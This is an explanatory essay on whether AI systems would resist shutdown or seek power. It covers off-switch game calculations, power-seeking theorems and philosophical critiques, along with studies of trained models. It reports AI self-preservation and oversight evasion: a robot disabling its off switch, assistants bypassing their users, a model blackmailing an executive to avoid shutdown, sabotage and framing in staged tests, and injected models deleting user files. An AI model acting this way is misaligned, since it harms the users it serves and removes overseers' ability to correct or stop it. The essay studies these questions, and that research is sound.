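When the robot has one coffee to fetch, it disables its switch to improve its expected reward by 4%. When there is no limit on the number of coffees, it can expect about six times as much reward if it disables the switch, and a penalty that seemed large enough for a single errand has almost no effect. The motive to disable the switch therefore grows stronger the longer a task lasts.

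The penalty needed to keep the robot from disabling the switch also grows with the stakes. If the robot were delivering a medicine worth 1,000, the penalty for a single errand would have to exceed 40. Urgency has the opposite effect. If each step of delay reduced the reward by a tenth, disabling the switch would yield only 0.90, and the robot would leave it alone.

A goal that looks limited can be open-ended. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it keeps checking. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for its time, it never has a reason to stop, and extra resources would let it check more thoroughly. Designers could prevent this by giving the agent a goal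 that it meets once it has probably made 32 paperclips, or by penalizing each check.

LeCun also objected that motives derived from a goal are much weaker than built-in ones. If they were strong, he argued, orangutans would try to dominate one another, since power should be as useful to them as to any other animal. But orangutans live mostly alone, so a female who dominated her neighbours would gain little, and we would expect the same behaviour even if derived motives were strong. The motive to do something purely as a means can also be strong enough to override a strong inborn urge. People having chemotherapy, for example, put up with severe nausea because they want to live long enough to see their children grow up.

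In the calculation, a derived motive is as strong as the difference that acting on it makes to the final goal. So LeCun is right that a built-in objective can outweigh a derived motive, as the penalty of 0.05 does for a single coffee. But the built-in objective has to carry enough weight and apply to the method the robot would use.

He also argued, fairly at the time, that the AI systems of 2019 were hardly autonomous. Engineers trained them to score well on an objective, and they then carried out their task without regard to that objective. A program that labels photographs doesn't compare plans, so the argument doesn't apply to it. It applies more naturally to today's agents, which receive a goal in a typed instruction and plan how to reach it, though experiments are needed to show whether they weigh their plans as the coffee robot does.

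Mitchell concluded in Quanta Magazine that the argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works, because people fetch coffee without seizing resources. But people on a coffee run do take small precautions, such as bringing money and looking both ways before crossing the road. They don't go further, because that would take far more effort than a coffee is worth and because they care about many other things. Bostrom allows for this in his version of the thesis, writing that agents without easy ways of gathering resources, or with rivals of similar power, may often find that it isn't worth the investment. He expects unlimited acquisition mainly from a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which could easily get more resources and use them for almost anything. Bostrom's thesis would lead us to expect restraint from people, so their restraint is weak evidence about how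 such a machine would behave.

Mitchell's objection works better against the step from having a goal to pursuing it regardless of everything else. A person fetching coffee would drop the errand if a neighbour collapsed on the stairs. The coffee robot ignores the neighbour because the example gives it a single goal, and a real machine needn't have only one. Mitchell quoted the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who observed that it is big corporations that really pursue one goal in this way. Russell made the same comparison in his debate with LeCun, describing fossil fuel companies as machines for maximising a fixed objective. Mitchell and Russell agree that people have already built something like this, but Mitchell thinks people who fear AI are wrongly projecting it onto machines, while Russell thinks engineers are about to repeat the mistake.

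### A robot that isn't sure what people want

As a remedy, Russell proposed in Scientific American that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, and that it should start out uncertain about what those values are. Such a machine could benefit from an off switch, because a person who presses it reveals that the machine was about to do something unwelcome.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) worked this out mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action. The person it works for knows how good or bad the action would be for her, but the robot doesn't. It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, it can switch itself off, or it can tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

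Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switching itself off: 0

Proposing the action and waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best, because a rational person will press the switch only if the action would have harmed her, and in that case the robot wouldn't want to go ahead either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

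This depends on the person having a reason to press the switch. If lightning had a 40% chance of disabling the robot regardless of what the robot was about to do, waiting in the storm would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than acting at once. So the same robot would protect itself from lightning but still let its owner switch it off.

However, the advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting yields 9.8 on average and waiting yields 9.9. The robot would then act without asking if asking reduced the value of waiting by 0.2, whereas in the first example asking would have to reduce it by more than 4.

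Human mistakes have a similar effect. Let e be the probability that the person gives the wrong answer, whichever answer is right. In the first example, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot will wait unless she is wrong more than 40% of the time. If the robot is 99% confident that the action is good, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, and it will bypass her if she is wrong more than 1% of the time. If it were certain that the action was good, it would bypass her if there were any chance of a mistake.

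Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always regard this as a flaw. If a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool, they write, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also assume that the person makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to leave the off switch working than a fixed error rate would. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

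Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, is more worried. He imagines a digital assistant called Rob that can book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking her first is worth 40.5, so Rob asks. But her answer might not reflect what she really wants, because she might have misspoken or be deceiving herself about what she can afford. If the chance of that is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

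Rob's reasoning is sound if its starting beliefs about Alice are sound. Russell and his colleagues wanted the robot to be uncertain because nobody knows how to write down human values correctly. Neth points out that it is presumably just as hard to give the robot correct starting beliefs about those values, and a robot with unjustified confidence will override people without good reason. Neth takes an example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot sure enough that people would accept the orange sky might go ahead without asking.

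Neth also questions whether a machine would always want to learn more, even when learning takes no effort or resources. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome sometimes prefer to avoid information, because it might mislead them. This may matter less in practice, since designers could choose not to build such agents, but he thinks people might want machines that share their caution about risk.

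The robot may also know something that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

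| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. Always asking therefore yields an average of 1. The assistant can raise that to 1.75 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. So the best policy has the assistant run some code without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and it wants exactly what she wants.

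This problem disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it knows, because she can then make every decision herself. But Garber and colleagues show that allowing only limited communication, or giving her more information, sometimes means the assistant defers to her less under the best policy.

The original game is also limited because the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. A robot that spends years observing people will grow more confident and gradually lose its reason to defer. This does little harm if it has learned correctly, but if its starting beliefs ruled out the truth, it will become confidently wrong and have no reason to let anyone correct it.

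Designers can't avoid this by keeping the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five objectives in strict order of priority, rather than relying on uncertainty alone. These include deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth, and the reward for the agent's task is limited in size. He proves that such an agent accepts correction in the off-switch game, even when each side has private information. If the coffee robot had these priorities, no number of coffees could justify disabling the switch, so nobody would have to raise the penalty as the task grew longer.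 Engineers would still have to define "accessible" well enough to cover the locked kitchen door, and find a way to train a system to have those priorities.

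## How strong the argument from shared means is

The coffee robot disables its switch because of one particular goal, but Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers machines with almost any goal. He and Omohundro supported it mainly with examples, and counterexamples are easy to find. A machine whose only goal was to shut itself down, for instance, would do so as soon as it could. Since 2019, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to work out more systematically what share of all possible goals would lead a machine to protect itself or seek power.

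### Counting goals

Suppose a machine will end up permanently in one of four states: off, making coffee, making tea or washing dishes. If we know nothing about its goal, we might treat every ranking of the four states as equally likely. Each state is then equally likely to come first, so the machine would choose shutdown in one case out of four. With 99 alternatives to being off, it would do so in one case out of 100.

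*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general theorem of this kind for Markov decision processes, the model Russell had in mind for the coffee robot. The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes being off the best state, we can exchange the reward for being off with the reward for making tea, and making tea becomes the best state. In this way, we can pair every goal that favours shutdown with one that favours tea, another that favours coffee, and so on. So if shutdown is only one of several permanent states the machine could reach, most ways of rearranging the rewards favour something else, ties aside.

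Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where at one point going left kills the player and leads to a "game over" screen that never changes, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

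POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can't change it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, because it can only get that state's reward. If it can move at once to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, and with 99 such states it is 0.99.

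The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can see which one it is in and always takes the best action for its reward function. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over the very long run. An agent that cared only about its next reward would often have no reason to keep its options open. In "most reward functions", every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, whether or not anyone would build a machine with those rewards. Turner and his co-authors only conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

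The assumption of perfect choice matters less than it might seem. A machine that picks its favourite of the four states 70% of the time, and otherwise picks one at random, still ends up off in one case out of four. So does a machine that always picks the state it likes least. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorem to many imperfect ways of making decisions. They found that the agent doesn't have to be optimal as long as it is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it to the other outcomes.

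### How the count depends on the list

The chance of shutdown fell from one in four to one in 100 only because the list of other states got longer. The philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He supposes that engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. A machine can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If there are 97 states in Dreamland and three outside, a Dreamland state comes first in 97 out of 100 rankings. By the theorem's reasoning, most machines would choose to enter Dreamland, so engineers could easily make them harmless.

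An obvious reply is that an intelligent machine would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same and treat Dreamland like being off. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that accepting it means abandoning the counting argument, because if a machine can treat 97 states as one, we can infer little from the number of states about what it will do.

The reply works better for a machine whose goal concerns the outside world. A coffee robot's goal depends on whether the coffee arrives, not on which sheep the robot counts, so it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it avoids shutdown. But this assumes something about the machine's goal, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

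In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also finds that the result depends on how one describes the choice. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires come from a random draw. Before the draw, no possible world is likely to suit her better than any other, and knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help predict how much she likes the rest. She can also care about how an outcome comes about. If she loves calculating the digits of pi, she may not want to pause to conquer humanity, even if conquest would eventually produce more digits.

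When Sia makes a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to choose either, whatever the acts are. A bias appears when one of the acts leads to further choices. In a game Gallow calls "Take or Wait", a new prize is on offer each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a one in ten chance of taking the first.

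That is the same arithmetic as in the shutdown example, so Turner and Gallow agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. If staying on leads to only one other outcome, a machine with random desires is as likely to choose shutdown as to stay on. The more outcomes it could choose between by staying on, the less likely it is to choose shutdown.

### Which of Bostrom's predictions hold up

Gallow finds a bias towards only one of the five shared means that Bostrom listed, which is keeping the same goals, and this bias appears in many decisions but not all. He finds no bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources.

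Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, A and B, or adopt new desires that will make her choose A. There are three possible results: A with her old desires, B with her old desires, and A with new ones. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires in two cases out of three.

Gallow's other two biases, which are not on Bostrom's list, are towards acts that allow more choices later and acts that leave less to chance. Sia values an act that could lead to many different worlds at the average of those worlds' values. Averages tend towards the middle, so such an act is seldom the best or the worst on offer. Gallow measures how predictable an act is by squaring the probability of each world it might lead to, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The result is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four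 equally likely outcomes.

This bias can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable one about 38% of the time and the others about 33% and 29%. He also proves that in a one-off choice, she has at least a 25% chance of picking any given act out of three, and at least a 12.5% chance out of four. The bias towards later choices can be much larger, as "Take or Wait" shows.

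Neither bias is the same as a will to live. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, a Sia with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. She might even find becoming more intelligent less attractive than the average option, since she can't easily predict what she would choose afterwards. Gallow is also unsure that getting rid of humanity would leave her with more choices, because other agents keep forcing her to make decisions.

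The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more favorable to Bostrom's list. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent's position by the "lotteries" available to it, meaning the sets of probabilities over outcomes that its choices could produce. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which a surviving agent could usually also get by doing nothing. The surviving agent could get others by acting, so survival usually adds options without removing any. The same applies to free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power often work like this too, but he is less confident about them.

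Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival largely because they define outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that being alive but doing nothing is the same outcome for the agent as being dead, which he admits is an idealisation. In Gallow's model, Sia can tell the two apart and may prefer either. Tarsney's assumption seems closer to the truth for a machine like the coffee robot, whose only goals are results in the world.

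### When one option gives more power than another

Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. If power is a weakly convergent goal, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. If power is strictly convergent, the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and if it is absolutely convergent, the agent is practically certain to. Tarsney assumes that the agent always maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything. He also assumes that its preferences are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any set of preferences.

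Whether power is convergent then depends on its definition, and he tries four:

| A position gives more power if it offers | How strongly agents converge on it |
|---|---|
| every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strictly |
| every lottery the other offers, with room to shift each one slightly in any direction | Absolutely |
| a match for every lottery the other offers once we relabel the outcomes, and at least one more | Weakly |
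| a match for every lottery after relabelling, with room to shift each one in any direction | Strictly |

Relabelling makes it possible to compare sets of different kinds of options, even when neither set contains the other. For example, a choice between tea and coffee gives as much power as a choice between cake and biscuits.

Gallow warned that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, it is useful in the same way as free birthday candles, which is no reason to predict that superintelligent machines will seek it. Tarsney answers that his results are simple but not trivial, because they imply that an agent will sometimes give something up or take a risk to gain power. Under the second definition, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain a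 more powerful position.

But he concedes that real choices rarely fit the first two definitions, since choosing one option nearly always rules out something that another allows. He then proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof uses two options that we can illustrate with ten outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Now take an agent that is easy to please, because it values nine of the outcomes at 1 and only one at 0, and another that is hard to please, because it values one at 1 and nine at 0. Their expected utilities are:

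| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants to avoid the single bad outcome, and the second wants the best chance of reaching the single good one. To say which option gives more power, we need to know which kind of agent it is, though not which particular outcomes it likes.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent could do better, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. So if an AI system had a good chance of gaining that much power, Tarsney thinks it would be tempted whatever its goals, unless its prospects were already very good or trying would require great sacrifices. In a world like today's,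 where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power means giving up a quiet private life, he thinks the thesis may predict relatively little. This fits Bostrom's own view that much depends on whether an agent has serious rivals.

A person can have even absolute power without anyone else losing out. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are all so meek that they would accept any topping anyone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way.

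### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

He argues that a prediction of catastrophe needs the third claim, and that the leading arguments don't support it. He doesn't try to establish the first two. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, partly because they don't find the prospect appealing. Gallow makes a similar point about the step from the first claim to the second: being a billionaire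 might help him, but he doesn't try to become one because he values his time more.

Thorstad thinks the theorem about shutdown might show that a machine already set on disempowering humanity would resist attempts to stop it, but not that machines are likely to have that goal. A machine could also avoid shutdown in order to help people or save the whales. He is right that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. But a machine that nobody can switch off is worrying even if it has no wish to disempower anyone, as Russell told Zador when they argued about the coffee robot.

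Another philosopher, Nathaniel Sharadin, finds a gap in the first claim. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, but he asks what baseline this is measured against. He finds counterexamples to several fixed baselines and concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action.

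Sharadin illustrates why this matters with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he eats people than if he eats poison. That gives nobody a reason to fear Brett, unless he has nothing else to eat. In the same way, gathering vast resources serves almost any goal better than gathering none, but this is dangerous only if a machine has no option in between. It would be alarming if vast resources served almost any goal better than moderate ones, but Sharadin thinks they don't. For example, if he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a dollar is as good as a million.

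He also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. On this view, an agent that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach gets closer to its goal with every grain it counts, but not by becoming rich.

The gum example is a little weaker than it looks, because a shopper with only one dollar might drop it on the way and would be safer with more. Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips for much the same reason. Still, earning a million dollars first would take far longer than buying the gum, so the shopper does better to go straight to the shop. Whether extra resources are worth getting depends on how much time, effort and risk it takes to get them.

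Many people expect these costs to be low for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that Sia's costs are low without knowing her desires. That is only partly right. Sia's desires determine whether she minds spending a year on a task, but with enough ability she could finish it in an afternoon.

Sharadin accepts that open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, are harder for his argument to deal with, but he replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He adds that having vast resources is different from pursuing them, which is difficult and can go badly wrong. That point applies to any machine with strong rivals. His point about possible goals is less reassuring, because people will choose many of the tasks machines work on, and an order to make a company as profitable as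 possible is open-ended even if such goals are rare among all possible goals.

### Possible goals and trained goals

Thorstad's last objection to the theorem is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, three quarters of the possible rearrangements favour a crime. But lengthening the list doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal, because his genes and upbringing didn't set his values at random. Turner and his colleagues had allowed for something like this, writing that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

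Thorstad also says that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This argument is weaker, because a machine might reach the right conclusion without being motivated to act on it, like the sociopaths Byrnes has known.

Turner came to doubt that his first theorem reveals much about trained systems. He and his colleagues added a footnote to a later version of the paper, cautioning that it treats reward functions as descriptions of a trained agent's goals. This is roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, and false in others. Turner now thinks of rewards mainly as a way of adjusting a system during training, much as Drexler does, and he has called the focus on optimal behaviour misleading for AI safety. He still considers the later work with Tadepalli informative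 about systems that choose by looking at consequences, but he has written that he sees no good evidence that future language models will become an existential threat without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task.

Some researchers have tried to include training in the mathematics. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent which learns any of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This comes closer to the question about real systems, because training never settles a system's preferences completely. A robot that has learned to deliver coffee without spilling it may never have had to choose between being off and something it has never seen. But whether the robot would avoid shutdown depends on which of the compatible goals training tends to produce. If training favours simple goals, or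 goals that resemble human ones, the robot's preferences in the new situation could be very different from preferences drawn at random.

A rough calculation suggests that the failure rate of training matters far more than the number of alternatives to shutdown. Suppose training produces a machine that accepts shutdown 90% of the time, and that in the other 10% its goal is effectively random. With three other states available, the machine avoids shutdown in 0.1 × 3/4 = 7.5% of cases. With 99 other states, the figure rises only to 9.9%. If training fails half the time instead, the figures are 37.5% and 49.5%. We can't derive the failure rate from any of the theorems. Tarsney doesn't claim that real machines will have anything like random goals, but he does remark that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

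Goals produced by training could also favour staying on more often than random goals do. Gallow accepts that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random. If the coffee robot wanted only to deliver coffee, it would never prefer to be off while there was coffee to deliver, whereas a machine with a random goal sometimes would.

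## How training can give a model motives nobody chose

Developers don't draw a language model's goals at random, but training can still leave it with motives that nobody meant to give it.

### Imitating people

A base model learns to predict the next word, and in a story the next word often depends on what a character wants. If a prisoner in a novel hears footsteps outside the cell, a model that accounts for the prisoner's fear will predict the next sentence better than one that doesn't. The same is true of a courtier's hope for promotion or a servant's plan to revolt. Writers fear death because of natural selection, and they write characters who fear it too, so the model learns that fear as a pattern in text.

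A base model can also write as a character who welcomes death. Post-training then teaches it to write mostly as one character, the helpful assistant that answers users, so the model's motives depend a lot on which traits the assistant takes from the other characters.

Cocola, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Story Imprinting*, tested whether a model takes on motives from human characters. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking suddenly insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Another AI system then chatted with the model about new topics, such as medicine and home safety. When this simulated user turned rude, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations. In one of them, it recommended bypassing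 a circuit breaker that kept tripping. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

We would call this spite in a person. The researchers planted it on purpose, but fewer than 2% of the stories were enough to produce it, and ordinary fiction contains plenty of people who retaliate.

Tastes can transfer too, even if no character mentions them. In another set of stories, the adviser gave good help with spreadsheets while the narration hinted at reluctance, for example by describing fingers that paused over the keyboard. After training on these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 was less likely to pick spreadsheet work when researchers offered it a choice.

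The assistant copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones. When the helpful characters habitually brought up bees and the dismissive ones brought up crows, the assistant mentioned bees more often. If this also holds for training on ordinary books, a chatbot may be influenced less by a vengeful tyrant than by a kind, competent doctor who is afraid of dying.

### Playing a part

In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues proposed understanding such behaviour as role-play. On this reading, a chatbot that begs not to be switched off is writing what a character in its position would say, and there may be nobody behind the character who wants to live. The same model could also play a machine that is glad to be switched off.

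Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained five small models to present themselves as more human. They asked questions such as "Do you fear death?" and rewarded the more human-like answers, as judged by the original model. The models learned to answer this way. The researchers also trained other copies to be more machine-like by reversing the sign of the reward. They take no position on whether any of the models feels anything.

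As Mitchell warned, a model can do real damage even if it is only playing a part. A model playing a threatened machine may have a real email account, for example. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a model threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair because he was about to shut it down.

The role-play reading helps with prediction. If a model is playing a part, its apparent motives should change when the situation suggests a different part, whereas the coffee robot would protect its off switch in any setting where doing so helped it deliver the coffee.

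### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have encouraged blackmail by accident, the bad behaviour might have spilled over from other training, or a gap in the safety training might have left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training.

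Anthropic's researchers now think a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all the safety examples were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In the blackmail test, the model had access to email and faced a crisis, and the researchers think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation well.

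Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three staged temptations: to blackmail, to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
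| Nearly three times as much text of that kind | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats in which the AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same chats without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values | 19% |

Training on good advice about other people's dilemmas improved the model's behavior a great deal, whereas thousands of examples of the right choice did little by themselves. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's values and stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

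These results show that Anthropic can change the behaviour, but they don't establish that stories about evil machines caused it. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" got its expectations of AI from science fiction. Their evidence comes from adding good examples rather than removing the bad stories, and good examples might help whatever the original cause was.

The model's written reasoning is also consistent with a different cause. In one transcript it wrote that its goal was to serve American interests and that its decommissioning "would end my ability to do so". This is the coffee robot's reasoning, and a model could arrive at it by planning, even if its training data contained nothing about HAL. The two causes are hard to separate because machines in fiction often reason this way too.

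In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did take the stories out. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch and asked each one thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do. Every question had a good option and a bad one that offered something like self-preservation or more resources. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

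| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI does affect how a model behaves, in the direction Anthropic proposed. But choosing at random would produce the bad option half the time, so 45% does not show a strong leaning towards evil. The model trained on very little text about AI still picked the bad option 31% of the time, and the extra bad examples made no difference on questions they didn't cover.

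After post-training, the version trained on extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a fault more easily if the model has already seen many examples of it. The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

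Stories about evil AI may therefore have contributed to the blackmail, but nobody has shown that they were the main cause. Anthropic has more evidence that its remedy works, since every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has scored zero on the test, according to The Next Web. But even a score of zero may not show how a model behaves in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, which brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but the model misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described four other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

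### A state that resembles pain

Models also learn from human writing how people describe pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, investigated whether a model's internal representation of pain affects what it does. As a model reads, it keeps its intermediate results in long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these while 25 models with public weights read sentences about physical injury, grief, humiliation and other kinds of pain, and control sentences about things like fear, anger or sunlight on the skin. They then subtracted one average from the other:

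pain direction = average activations for pain − average activations for controls

The researchers removed the main ways in which the control sentences differed from one another. This left a list of numbers that they could add to a model's activations while it wrote, without mentioning pain in the prompt. With these numbers added, models continuing a sentence about filling in a form or putting away a receipt wrote that they were worthless or a failure, and almost never mentioned a body.

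Without any injection, activity along the pain direction rose when a user insulted or manipulated the model, but not when a user described their own suffering. Threats of shutdown scored 0.70 standard deviations above the model's average on a fear direction and only 0.23 on the pain direction.

To test whether the state affected choices, the researchers used three Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights. They first fine-tuned the models to stop replying that an AI has no feelings. Each model then chose between two buttons, one of which would supposedly relieve its pain at the user's expense. Without the injection, the two larger models chose that button at most 4% of the time. With the injection, they chose it much more often:

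| What the relief button also did | 32 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Made the model's next answer worse | 25% | 68% |
| Deleted the user's files | 30% | 56% |
| Deleted photos of the user's children | 55% | 71% |

Injecting random numbers of the same overall size also made these models more likely to harm the user, but the increase was 6 to 39 percentage points smaller than with the pain direction. The smallest model gave less consistent results.

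The first version of the paper, from September 2026, concluded that the models were causing harm to get relief. The models also pressed the button again far more often when it secretly left the injection running. The researchers changed their minds after further experiments, and the current version reports that the harmful choices do not track relief. The 32-billion-parameter model deleted the photos 55% of the time when it was promised relief, but 75% of the time when it was promised nothing. When relief was available without giving anything up or harming anybody, the injected model chose it less often than the normal one, 56% against 86%. The difference in repeat presses between working and fake buttons was also almost as large with random injections.

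So the models often harmed the user, but apparently not to end the pain. The 32-billion-parameter model also chose to delete its own weights 75% of the time, the opposite of what a drive to survive would produce. It still answered 99.6% of simple factual questions correctly, so it wasn't simply too confused to choose. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest a comparison with animals that stop trying to escape pain they can't avoid.

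They don't claim that the models are conscious or that the state is pain. The injection may instead have made a model play a character in pain. At half the dose, most choices stayed close to normal. When users insulted the model without any injection, it never chose the harmful button in 560 trials.

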